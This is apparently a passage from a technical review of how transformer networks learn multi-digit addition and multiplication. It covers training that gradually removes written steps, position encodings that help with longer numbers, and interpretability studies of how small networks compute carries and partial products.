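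Models that had internalized the steps also did much worse on numbers sampled differently from those in training, and their accuracy on those numbers fell as training removed more tokens. Models that wrote the steps did almost as well on those numbers as on ones like the training data. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on random numbers of the same length, so their 99% may not hold for unusual numbers, such as ones made up mostly of nines.

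#### Why gradual removal can work

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that stepwise internalization succeeds on one task. The network gets a string of random zeros and ones and has to say whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. If the secret positions in 10110 are the first, third and fourth, those positions hold three ones, an odd number, so the answer is 1.

This is hard to learn from answers alone. A network that uses all but one of the secret positions still does no better than guessing, so training gives no signal that it is nearly right. The written steps give the result after each secret position, in this case 1, 0 and 1.

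The first result depends on one position, which is easy to find. Once that step is removed, the network must give the second result directly, which requires finding only one position beyond the one it has already learned. Each further removal adds one more position, until the network gives the final answer directly. The number of calculations needed for training grows at most polynomially with the string's length, and the trained network is correct on every string.

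The proof uses a simplified one-layer transformer with a built-in component that distinguishes odd from even, so training only has to find the positions. The proof doesn't cover multiplication, but it offers a plausible reason why removing the steps slowly and from the beginning works better, which is that each stage requires only a little more than the model can already do.

#### Training without a schedule

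A fixed order of stages may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a random mixture of examples with all, some or none of the steps, and told each model how long its reply should be. A single model learned both to answer directly and to write out the full steps. When it wrote the steps, it did better on unfamiliar numbers than a model trained by gradually removing the steps.

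This would avoid having to choose how fast to remove tokens, and removal smoothing already does something slightly similar. Tsilivis and colleagues tested the mixture on running totals, and tested a similar mixture on secret positions with a simpler kind of network. They didn't try it on multiplication, where the written steps are much longer.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) also changes the training examples in stages, but it replaces written steps with vectors that the network produces one after another. The network still gets extra passes through its layers before it answers, so success with this method wouldn't show that a network can do the whole calculation when it answers directly.

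## Marking each digit's place so that longer numbers work

Each network that Deng and colleagues trained by stepwise internalization multiplies numbers of a single length, and Shen and colleagues' padded network handles numbers only up to a maximum length they set before training. People who can add five-digit numbers can also add fifty-digit ones, because the method is the same in every column. *Length generalization* means getting the right answer on numbers longer than any in the training data. Several groups have tried to achieve it by marking each digit's place more clearly for the network, which works well for addition but much less well for multiplication.

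### Why ordinary positions fail

Ordinary *absolute* position encoding counts tokens from left to right and gives each position its own learned vector (a list of numbers). Suppose a network has trained on sums of numbers with up to three digits and then gets a five-digit sum.

| Sum | Position of the first number's units digit | Position of the second number's units digit | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
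| 653 + 149 = 802 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 24653 + 31149 = 55802 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

In the first sum, the network has to add the digits at positions 3 and 7. In the second, those positions hold the hundreds digit of one number and the ten-thousands digit of the other, so the same rule adds digits with different place values. Training also never adjusted the vectors for positions 13 to 17, because no three-digit sum has more than 12 tokens.

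Padding all numbers to the same width doesn't remove the second problem. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) padded their numbers and trained transformers on sums of up to five digits. The best model with absolute positions got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, and none solved longer sums. The researchers argue that such a network has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. They checked this with a version of addition that ignores carries, in which 99 and 35 give 24. The models still failed on longer numbers, but they nearly always got the five leftmost digits right, the positions they had trained on.

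More varied training data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) added zeros to the right of both numbers in their training sums, which moved the other digits into higher positions. The network got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but still failed on longer sums without the added zeros. In ten-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units digit, the easiest one. In the shifted sums, the lowest digits were always zeros when the highest positions were in use, and the network had apparently learned to rely on that.

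### Position numbers for one sum

*Relative* position encoding uses the distance between two tokens instead of their positions. In the version that both groups tested, the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$A_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left((W_Q z_i)^\top (W_K z_j + p_{i-j})\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the network's current vector at position $i$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $p_{i-j}$ is a learned vector for that distance. The softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

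Sabbaghi and colleagues put blanks in front of short numbers. If there is room for five digits, 653 + 49 becomes _ _ 6 5 3 + _ _ _ 4 9. The units digits are then at positions 5 and 11, and the tens digits are at 4 and 10. Matching digits are always six positions apart, so the network can use one rule for all columns.

Other methods write the place of each digit into the position numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call their version *Abacus embeddings*. It works as follows:

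1. Write all numbers in reversed digit order.
2. Restart the count at the first digit of each number, and give other symbols a 0.
3. During training, start the count at a random number from 1 to $k$ (usually 100), using the same start for every number in a batch of problems.
4. When testing the network, always start at 1.

The random start matters because every position number needs its own learned vector. A three-digit number whose count starts at 80 trains the vectors for 80, 81 and 82, which the network will later need for much longer numbers.

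Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed nearly the same method. They pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer, and they also start from a random number in training. This is how the methods number 653 + 49 = 702:

| Encoding | Tokens | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 6 5 3 + 4 9 = 7 0 2 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
| Abacus, when tested | 3 5 6 + 9 4 = 2 0 7 | 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |
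| Abacus, in training with a start of 41 | 3 5 6 + 9 4 = 2 0 7 | 41 42 43 0 41 42 0 41 42 43 |
| Position coupling, with a start of 6 | 6 5 3 + 0 4 9 = 2 0 7 0 | 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 |

In the last row, the three units digits (3, 9 and 2) are all numbered 8, and the three tens digits are all numbered 7. In the Abacus rows, the units digits all have the first number of the count.

An older method, *index hints*, puts the same information into the text by placing a letter before each digit, so the sum becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2. This doubles the length of the problem, and the network also has to write the letters in the answer.

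### Adding longer numbers

The networks in these experiments trained only on sums and their answers, and they answered directly. The table shows the best result, in percent, that Jelassi and colleagues got at each length after training on numbers of up to five digits.

| Position encoding | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 21.3 |

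With more training data, the researchers' widest networks still got at least 75% of answers right at 17 digits. The results depend on the network's design in ways that are hard to predict. Making an ordinary transformer larger lowered its accuracy at 15 digits from 97.2% to 47.3%, but enlarging one that reuses the same layer raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 98.3%.

Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same kind of encoding and report that it extends from 5-digit sums to sums of up to 50 digits. But accuracy fluctuated a lot during training and dropped abruptly at 50 digits, where the numbers filled the whole width and left no blanks between them. The researchers used a small set of longer sums to choose which stage of training to evaluate. They didn't train the network on those sums, but someone without any long examples couldn't choose this way.

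The remaining errors mostly come from carries that pass through several columns whose digits add up to 9. In 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000, the carry from the units passes through four such columns. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply as these cascades get longer, but that consecutive carries do little harm when each column adds up to 10 or more on its own. Training on more cascades improved accuracy, even on cascades longer than any in the training data.

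Tests on random numbers barely measure this weakness. Only one in ten pairs of digits adds up to 9, so a carry passes through five or more such columns in a row in roughly one in 2,000 random 100-digit sums. A network can therefore score 99% on random sums and still be unreliable on numbers chosen to be difficult.

#### Looped layers and input injection

McLeish and colleagues trained each 16-layer transformer for a day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They then tested the networks on longer numbers, of up to 100 digits. With Abacus embeddings alone, the networks got 92.9% right on average. Two changes to the architecture raised this to 99.1%.

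The first was *input injection*, which adds the original question to the input of every layer, so the network doesn't have to preserve it from layer to layer. The second was *looped layers*, which means passing the data through the same block of eight layers twice instead of through 16 different layers. Looping halved the errors compared with a 16-layer network that already had input injection, although the looped network had about half as many weights (64 million instead of 122 million).

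Looping also helped networks without Abacus embeddings, so the two improvements don't depend entirely on each other. It may help because long addition repeats the same step. But Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, found that looping works only if the network handles position in a suitable way. Their networks tracked five coloured balls through a series of swaps, a non-arithmetic task that also repeats one operation many times. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, a looped network with input injection got 90.6% of cases with 11 to 19 swaps right when it had no position encoding, but only 18.0% when it used absolute positions. Even the best looped networks did hardly better than chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

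#### Position coupling with a single layer

Cho and colleagues got similar results for addition with much smaller networks. The table shows the longest problems that one-layer networks solved. A length counts as solved if the median accuracy of eight runs was above 95%.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
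| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The last two results could be underestimates, because these networks had no position numbers beyond 200 digits. A network with a larger range of position numbers, trained on sums of up to 160 digits, did well on sums of up to 500 digits. Like Sabbaghi and colleagues, the researchers used long sums (200 digits) to decide which stage of training to keep.

They also prove that addition is expressible for such a small network. A single layer with two attention units can add numbers of up to

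$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the length of the vector for each token. A vector of only 37 numbers is enough for 1,022 digits. Without any position information, a single layer can't tell 12 from 21, and the researchers calculate that it can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

Trained networks with one to five layers performed about equally well, and those with six layers did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that a deeper network is more likely to learn a shortcut that works only at the trained lengths. One-layer networks needed padding and reversed answers to come close to perfect accuracy.

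### Multiplying longer numbers

Relative positions barely helped networks multiply numbers longer than those they were trained on. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits, giving the answer directly. The networks got 98.9% to 100% right at the trained length, but 0% when the first number had six digits. With multipliers of one or two digits, the best result at six digits was 16.9%, and every result was 0% by seven digits.

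Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that distance is less useful in multiplication because the digits being multiplied are not a fixed distance apart. In 4,297 × 56, for example, the 6 multiplies every digit of 4,297. The researchers gave each digit of the short number its own vector, which is the same whichever position attends to it, and used relative positions for everything else. After training on 5-digit by 3-digit multiplication, the network kept 90% of its original accuracy when the longer number had 16 digits. It still answered directly, but the shorter number never had more than three digits.

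Cho and colleagues got further with multiplying by two-digit numbers. Networks with two or more layers, trained on problems whose first number had up to 40 digits, could handle first numbers of about 90 digits. Single-layer networks couldn't learn even the lengths they were trained on.

#### Adding a few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues also extended multiplication to longer numbers without a new encoding, using a method they call *priming*. They replaced 50 of the 5,000 first factors in the training set with 35-digit numbers and trained on the mixture from the start. The network then reached nearly 100% accuracy on both 5-by-3 and 35-by-3 multiplication.

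The alternative was to train on short numbers first and long ones afterwards. That took about 1,000 long examples, 20 times as many, and afterwards the network could no longer multiply the short ones.

Training went through the 50 long examples 1,500 times, which makes 75,000 exposures to long multiplications. The three-digit multipliers also seem to have changed from one pass to the next, so the network probably trained on far more than 50 different long problems. Still, it can't have memorized the answers for the new 35-digit numbers it got right, because the training examples covered only 50 of the roughly $9 \times 10^{34}$ possible 35-digit numbers.

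A primed network works only at lengths that are in its training data, so priming isn't length generalization in the strict sense. A network primed with 35-digit numbers couldn't multiply 20-digit ones, and one primed with only even lengths learned only even lengths. To cover everything from 6 to 35 digits, the researchers needed 500 long examples, a tenth of the training set, and then got over 95% accuracy at every length. Priming can therefore cover a known range with relatively few long examples, but its success is poor evidence that the network has learned a general procedure.

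#### When both numbers are long

McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers with Abacus embeddings to multiply two numbers of up to 15 digits each, using eight times as much computation as for addition. The networks answered directly and were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on. They did better than Shen and colleagues' network at multiplying two 15-digit numbers, and they didn't need padding.

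The skill at multiplication didn't extend to longer numbers. McLeish and colleagues list multiplication among the tasks where they show length generalization, but Cho and colleagues describe the same results as near-perfect at the trained lengths and poor beyond them. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) says that Abacus embeddings take networks from 20-digit "arithmetic" to 100 digits, which is true of addition but not of multiplication.

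The difference between the two operations probably comes from how much there is to add up in each column. When two numbers are added, a column never totals more than 19, including the carry, however long the numbers are. When a number is multiplied by a two-digit number, the limit is 179. But when two numbers of equal length are multiplied, the limit grows with their length, from 890 at ten digits to 1,790 at twenty. To multiply longer numbers, a network trained on ten-digit ones would have to add more partial products per column than it did in training and handle totals larger than any in its training, and marking each digit's place doesn't help with that.

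This would also explain why networks that can add two numbers of any reasonable length have trouble adding many numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained networks to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Networks that gave the answer directly had close to zero accuracy beyond that range, whichever position encoding they used.

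This changed when the networks wrote a running total after each number, so that they only had to add two numbers at a time. With position coupling, two-layer networks added up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits with a median accuracy of at least 90%. The largest of these problems requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so the error rate per token must have been around one in 10,000.

For multiplication, the same study used three sets of position numbers. The steps for 37 × 925 begin with the products of 37 and each digit of 925, with their digits reversed:

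| Product | As written | Place within the product | Digit of 925 | Place in the final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 × 5 = 185 | 5 8 1 | 2 3 4 | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 |
| 37 × 2 = 074 | 4 7 0 | 2 3 4 | 2 2 2 | 3 4 5 |
| 37 × 9 = 333 | 3 3 3 | 2 3 4 | 3 3 3 | 4 5 6 |

The numbers in the third column also mark the digits of 37 (2 marks the 7 and 3 marks the 3), and those in the fourth mark the digits of 925. The last column shifts each product one place further than the one before, as people do on paper. The network then adds the products one by one, writing the running totals 00185, 00925 and finally 34225, again with their digits reversed.

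After training on numbers of up to ten digits, these networks multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. According to the researchers, no one had previously extended multiplication to longer lengths in both numbers at once. The networks had to write out the steps to do this. When they had to answer directly, they didn't learn multiplication even at the lengths they were trained on, with or without position coupling.

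That last failure is hard to reconcile with the direct answers that McLeish and colleagues got at 15 digits and Shen and colleagues at 12. Both groups used deeper networks, with 12 layers for Shen and colleagues and the equivalent of 16 for McLeish and colleagues, compared with six in this study, and both trained very heavily. A lack of easy problems probably didn't cause the failure, since about 19% of the problems had a one-digit number, which was more than enough for Shen and colleagues. So a network seems able to learn direct multiplication of long numbers within the trained lengths if it is deep enough and trains for long enough. None of these experiments extends this to problems where both factors are longer than those in training.

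Systems that are not transformers and do not answer directly can multiply much longer numbers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, to multiply using written steps and a tool. After training on problems whose first number had up to 20 digits, it worked perfectly up to 1,000 digits. Wei's cellular automaton extends to 4,096 bits.

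### Who lines up the digits

A fair objection to all of these methods is that a person has already solved part of the problem. The position numbers mark which digits are units, so the network doesn't discover for itself that units belong with units. Cho and colleagues accept this, describing position coupling as a way to build the *known* structure of a task into a network and leaving the discovery of unknown structure to future work. In their later study, they add that choosing the steps and position numbers still relies heavily on intuition.

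McLeish and colleagues' partial answer is that lining up the digits was the main obstacle. They tested this with a task that involves no arithmetic. The network gets two rows of zeros and ones, such as 001 and 00000, and has to copy the single 1 to the same place in a row as long as the longer one, giving 00100. Networks with other encodings had trouble with longer rows even on this task, and Abacus embeddings helped a lot. This suggests that earlier failures at addition came more from how the networks represented positions than from an inability to add. The network still has to learn to add digits and handle carries by itself.

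Pretrained language models can work out some of the alignment without place marks. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 process each digit place in a sum along a separate internal pathway, even when a single token holds several digits. These models get at least 98.5% of the study's simple sums right. They learned this from ordinary text, so the marks may matter mainly for long numbers, which are rare there.

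A built-in alignment can also lower accuracy. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. On longer numbers, Abacus embeddings scored 68.6%, compared with 55.3% for FIRE, an encoding based on the distance between tokens. On longer lists, Abacus scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. Using both encodings together roughly matched the better result in each case.

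#### The highest position number

A network also can't use position numbers it has never trained on. With random starts of up to 100 and training numbers of up to 20 digits, Abacus embeddings cover numbers of up to about 120 digits. In position coupling, researchers set the equivalent limit by choosing a maximum position number before training.

McLeish and colleagues reply that the limit is easy to raise by choosing a larger range of random starts. With a larger range, they reached 6.8 times the trained length in one experiment. But the networks struggled with the highest position numbers, because random starts rarely reach them and so training seldom adjusts their vectors. They argue that more training should fix this. A larger range still leaves a limit, though, whereas the school method works for numbers of any length.

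In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) try another way to avoid unfamiliar positions. During training, they draw position values at random from a continuous range instead of counting in whole numbers, so the values in a longer text are no longer new to the network. They report better results on longer inputs and on tests of common sense. Their method doesn't mark each digit's place, so it addresses the problem of unfamiliar positions but not the alignment of digits.

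### Repeated runs and language models

Earlier results depended heavily on chance. According to McLeish and colleagues, when Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained networks with index hints, changing only the random seed could move accuracy from nearly perfect on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit sums. Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints, which failed completely at 70 digits and above.

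The newer encodings are more reliable. All five networks that McLeish and colleagues trained for 120-digit addition got at least 95% of sums right at that length. Cho and colleagues report medians over eight runs, so a single lucky run can't explain their results.

Some comparisons are still based on each design's best run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine position encodings and scores each one by the greatest length that any of its five runs reached. This can show whether training can ever produce a network that extends that far, but not how often it will.

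With either Abacus embeddings or position coupling, models can add two numbers more than six times as long as those in training. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) gives a lower figure for this kind of work, two to three times the trained length, with high but not perfect accuracy. That figure is too pessimistic for addition but about right for multiplication with written steps, and accuracy is imperfect for both.

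It is less clear whether any of this would improve a general-purpose language model. McLeish and colleagues trained only on arithmetic and similar tasks, and they name the lack of natural language as their study's main limitation. But they showed that Abacus embeddings improve addition when combined with FIRE or with rotary encoding, which most open language models use. A program could also find the numbers in a text, reverse them and assign the place marks automatically. Models that read several digits as one token would first have to switch to reading each digit as a separate token.

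Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a small step in this direction. They put up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the two numbers and gave the digit places to a few dedicated attention units. Addition and multiplication still worked on numbers about as long as before. However, random tokens are much easier to ignore than real sentences, which often contain dates, prices and other numbers unrelated to the calculation.

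Two recent studies of pretrained models use methods that don't mark each digit's place. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that some number tokens fit a model's wave-like pattern less precisely than others, and that correcting them improves its arithmetic. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether the ability to handle longer inputs transfers from one task to a related one, using small transformers and SmolLM, a pretrained language model. Its tasks include reversed addition and multiplying a long number by 3 with written steps.

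## What inspection of trained networks shows about failure and success

Accuracy scores don't show which part of a multiplication a network fails to do. To find out, Bai and colleagues compared the internal workings of their two small transformers, the one that learned 4-by-4 multiplication through stepwise internalization and the one that failed after answer-only training. Each has two layers, with four attention units, called *heads*, per layer. This was the smallest design that succeeded with stepwise internalization, and 4-by-4 was the simplest multiplication on which the two kinds of training gave such different results.

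### Which digits affect the answer

Bai and colleagues looked for signs of the *running sum*, their name for a column sum plus its incoming carry:

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$$

In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the digit products in the hundreds column add up to 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 18. Adding the carry of 1 from the tens column gives 19, so the hundreds digit is 9 and 1 is carried to the thousands column.

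The researchers first replaced one digit of a factor with a random digit and measured how much the network's score for each digit of the answer changed. They used 1,000 problems for every combination of input digit and answer digit. In the network that multiplies correctly, the score for each answer digit changed when they replaced the input digits that it depends on. In the answer-only network, the scores for the middle digits of the answer didn't change as they should when the researchers replaced the lower digits of the factors, even though carries from those lower digits can change the middle digits.

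The second test used *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. Bai and colleagues trained probes on the numbers halfway through the second layer to estimate the running sum for five places of the answer, from the hundreds upwards. The probes were much more accurate on the successful network.

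A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Still, the poor readings from the answer-only network fit its wrong answers, because a network with no usable running sum for a place has little to base that digit on.

### Storing partial products at earlier tokens

The successful network has only two layers, too few to do long multiplication row by row, so it spreads the computation over many tokens. In the first layer, each head at each position attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at that position. When the network later predicts a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

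Both factors are written with their digits reversed, so the network receives 8,331 × 5,015 as 1 3 3 8 × 5 1 0 5. The table traces the hundreds digit of the answer, using the numbers from this example. Bai and colleagues worked out the pattern from attention averaged over 1,000 problems that were not in the training data.

| Where the network stores the pair | Digit of 8,331 | Digit of 5,015 | Partial product | Column |
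|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit of 5,015 | 3 (hundreds) | 5 (units) | 15 | Hundreds |
| Hundreds digit of 5,015 | 3 (tens) | 1 (tens) | 3 | Hundreds |
| Hundreds digit of 5,015 | 1 (units) | 0 (hundreds) | 0 | Hundreds |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 (tens) | 5 (units) | 15 | Tens |
| Units digit of the answer | 1 (units) | 1 (tens) | 1 | Tens |

The first three rows give a hundreds column sum of 18, and the last two give a tens column sum of 16, which carries 1 to the hundreds. The units product, 1 × 5, can also affect the carry. Bai and colleagues aren't sure how the network gets this product, but it matters much less here than the other products.

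Storing the pairs early compensates for having too few heads. Four heads can gather at most four pairs at one position, but ten partial products can affect the thousands digit. The pattern also supports Deng and colleagues' explanation that stepwise internalization works better than distillation because the network can spread the calculation over all the tokens of the question.

An attention head can't multiply two digits by itself, because it only takes a weighted average. If a head gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to the digit $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$, its output is roughly

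$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors that the head produces for the two digits. The possible outputs form what mathematicians call a *Minkowski sum*, which contains every point of one set added to every point of another. Plotted in three dimensions, they form clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and the points inside each cluster repeat the shape that the clusters form together. Each pair of digits can therefore have its own location, from which a later component of the network can look up the product. Bai and colleagues describe their account of the network as partial, and it doesn't trace this lookup.

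### Digits on two pentagons

The successful network also arranges the ten digits in its last layer as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. Digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, are at matching corners. This arrangement is made up of waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those that appear in pretrained models' number tokens.

Bai and colleagues measured how well six wave terms reproduce the network's numbers for the ten digits. The typical fit ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.84 for the vectors that represent the digits at the input, 0.95 for the weights of the last component and 0.99 for the last layer's output. Six such terms would reach about 0.56 on average for ten random numbers, so 0.84 is much less striking than 0.99. Adding the remaining waves makes the fit perfect, as it would for any ten numbers, because there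 are then ten terms.

The answer-only network shows no obvious pattern. However, the plots compare the two networks at the hundreds digit, which the answer-only network also eventually learned. A network can apparently get a digit right without the prism, so the prism may be convenient for representing digits but not required for multiplying.

### The middle digits that answer-only training never masters

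The loss for each digit of the answer shows when the network learns that digit. With answer-only training, the loss for the units, tens and leading digits dropped almost to zero early on, and the loss for the hundreds digit did so later. The loss for the other four digits, from the thousands to the millions, never dropped that far. These digits were the only remaining source of error, so all further weight updates came from them, but their loss stopped falling. The same thing happened in a 12-layer network.

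Bai and colleagues conclude that training reaches a *local optimum*, where no small change to the weights improves the result although much better weights exist elsewhere. The network gets about 81% of digits right, so it is not only guessing the middle digits. If it always got four digits right and guessed the other four, it would score about 55%.

Small improvements might not help, because only the last digit of a column's total counts, so having most of the partial products is often no better than having few of them. For example, the thousands column of 8,331 × 5,015 holds 40, 3, 0 and 5, which add up to 49 with the carry of 1. A network that includes everything except the 5 gets 44 and writes a 4 instead of a 9. Tsilivis and colleagues' task with secret positions has the same problem in a purer form.

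Carries alone produce a milder version of this pattern. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit, again with direct answers, and sorted the training examples by the calculation each digit requires. The network first learned products that don't produce a carry, then products that do, along with the carries themselves. After a delay, it learned to add an incoming carry. Last, it learned to compute digits that both receive a carry and pass one on.

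A version with three heads shows why those digits are difficult. When it predicts a digit, the heads attend to three neighbouring digits of the long number, which isn't enough when a carry passes through several places in a row, as in 47,134 × 9 = 424,206. With reversed answers, one head attends mainly to the digits already written, which contain the effect of earlier carries. When Qiu and colleagues switched off the head that handles the current digit's product, the loss on basic products rose considerably, but switching off any other head hardly affected it. Accuracy in the usual digit order was 66.2% with one head, 89.8% with three and 91.2% with six, and the extra heads mostly duplicated the work of the first three.

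### A hint about the running sum

If the answer-only network fails because it never assembles the running sum, then training it to do so should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues tested this with the second loss that brought their two-layer network to 99% without written steps. Two heads in the second layer had to predict the running sum for each of the eight places, and the total loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

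where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

For 8,331 × 5,015, the eight targets are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. Their last digits, 5 6 9 9 7 7 1 4, are the answer in reversed order, which the network is given anyway. The hint adds only the tens digits, which are the carries.

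With the hint, each partial product the network adds can also lower the loss, even if the final digit is still wrong. For a running sum of 49, leaving out the 5 gives a squared error of 25, while leaving out the 40 gives 1,600. This effect on the loss may be as important as the carries.

The network learned the outer digits first, as before, but then continued inwards and finished with the hundred-thousands digit. Its first layer gathers pairs of digits much as the network trained by stepwise internalization does. It also has a head in the second layer that attends at once to all the input digits an answer digit depends on, so the two methods probably don't lead to exactly the same calculation.

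This is the strongest evidence that the architecture isn't the obstacle at this size. Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly, and training can find suitable weights from a random start without using written solutions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the hint is specific to multiplication and hope that others will find hints that work for many tasks. The result doesn't prove that combining distant digits was the only difficulty, since the hint both supplies the carries and rewards partial progress.

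He et al. found a close parallel outside multiplication. They trained networks to determine a yes-or-no property of a list that depends on whether a certain count is odd or even. Networks trained only on the final answer scored between 48% and 50% on lists of 16 to 64 items, no better than guessing, and training for 120,000 steps didn't help. The networks learned the property only when training also gave them the correct intermediate result at every position.

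### Carries on a ring

Bai and colleagues changed the inputs to their networks but not the internal numbers, so their evidence doesn't directly show that the network uses what the probes find. Satariyan and colleagues tested for such use in their own network, which multiplies four-digit numbers directly when there are spaces between the digits. It writes the highest digit first, so it can't read a carry from the lower digits, which it hasn't written yet.

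The network predicts each digit from the space just before it. When plotted, the network's internal vectors at one of these spaces form a ring. For the thousands digit, the position around the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. By the last layer this order has disappeared, and the points cluster by the digit the network is about to write.

To test whether the network uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues copied the vector at a space from one problem into another, a method called *activation patching*. They paired problems with the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries. Suppose the thousands column sums to 23 in both problems, with a carry of 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The correct digits are then 3 and 8. If the vector from the second problem contains the carry, copying it into the first should change the 3 to an 8.

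After the first two of the six layers, copying any single vector had this effect in at most 11% of cases. Copying the vector at the space before the thousands digit worked in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. When the researchers replaced the vector in all of the first five layers and varied the difference between the carries, the digit changed by the expected amount at least 95% of the time. That result is good evidence that the network relies on this information.

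The network handles the carry into the next digit up, the ten-thousands, differently. It first appears at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, which the network writes earlier and which also depends on that carry. Some of the carry information later reaches the space before the ten-thousands digit, but copying the vector there after the fifth layer worked in just 15% of cases.

Most of the network's remaining mistakes are in the two middle digits, and they are nearly always off by one, which is what a slightly wrong position on the ring would produce. The paired problems have the same column sum, so the test can't distinguish the carry from the running sum. The ring may therefore contain the same quantity that Bai and colleagues read out with their probes.

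These networks were trained only on multiplication, so general-purpose models may calculate differently. According to Satariyan and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that pretrained language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb, each for a certain range of inputs, and found no part of the models dedicated to carries.

### Size, data and format

Bai and colleagues say that scale doesn't help, because a 12-layer network with eight heads failed just like the two-layer one. They add that MathGLM-2B still levels off at 95%, but that is a very different outcome from 1%. The table compares the direct answers of models trained on multiplication problems with only the final answers shown, although MathGLM's training records also include expressions with several operations.

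| Network | Layers | Training examples | 4-by-4 products right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' small network | 2 | 80,800 | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues' larger network | 12 | 80,800 | about 1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 808,000 | 29% |
| MathGLM-10M | 15 | 50 million, mixed | 79.7% |
| MathGLM-2B | 40 | 50 million, mixed | 94.9% |

Accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Network size alone can't explain the increase, because MathGLM-10M has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-2 Small and does far better. Using a larger network did not improve accuracy with 80,800 examples, but raised it by 15 percentage points with 50 million. A larger network may therefore help only when it has enough training data.

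However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. GPT-2 Small had already been trained on text, while the other networks started from random weights. MathGLM's training records include easier problems with short numbers, whereas the networks of Bai and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues were trained only on pairs of four-digit numbers. The amount of training also differs. Yang and colleagues varied the amount of data separately, from 1 million to 50 million records, and found that more data helped, especially in larger models. But they describe this effect for arithmetic overall, not for direct answers to 4-by-4 problems.

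Chance may also play a part, since after answer-only training GPT-2 Medium did far better on these problems than the larger GPT-2 Large.

Two other studies show that the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Satariyan and colleagues used a million examples both with and without spaces, and only the spaced format worked. Shen and colleagues' network got 100% of 4-by-4 products right after training on 300,000 problems of mixed lengths. Since all 25 combinations of lengths were equally likely, only about 12,000 of those problems were 4-by-4, less than a sixth as many as Bai and colleagues used.

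Two differences in training could explain why Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed where Shen and colleagues' succeeded. About 36% of Shen and colleagues' problems had a one-digit factor, while Bai and colleagues' factors all have four digits. Shen and colleagues also trained on 90 million examples, while the longest run that Bai and colleagues report, of 60 epochs, used fewer than 5 million, counting repetitions. Padding and reversed products don't explain the failure, because Bai and colleagues' four-digit factors need no padding and their answers are reversed too. Both remaining explanations would be easy to test by adding short problems to Bai and colleagues' training data and by training for longer.

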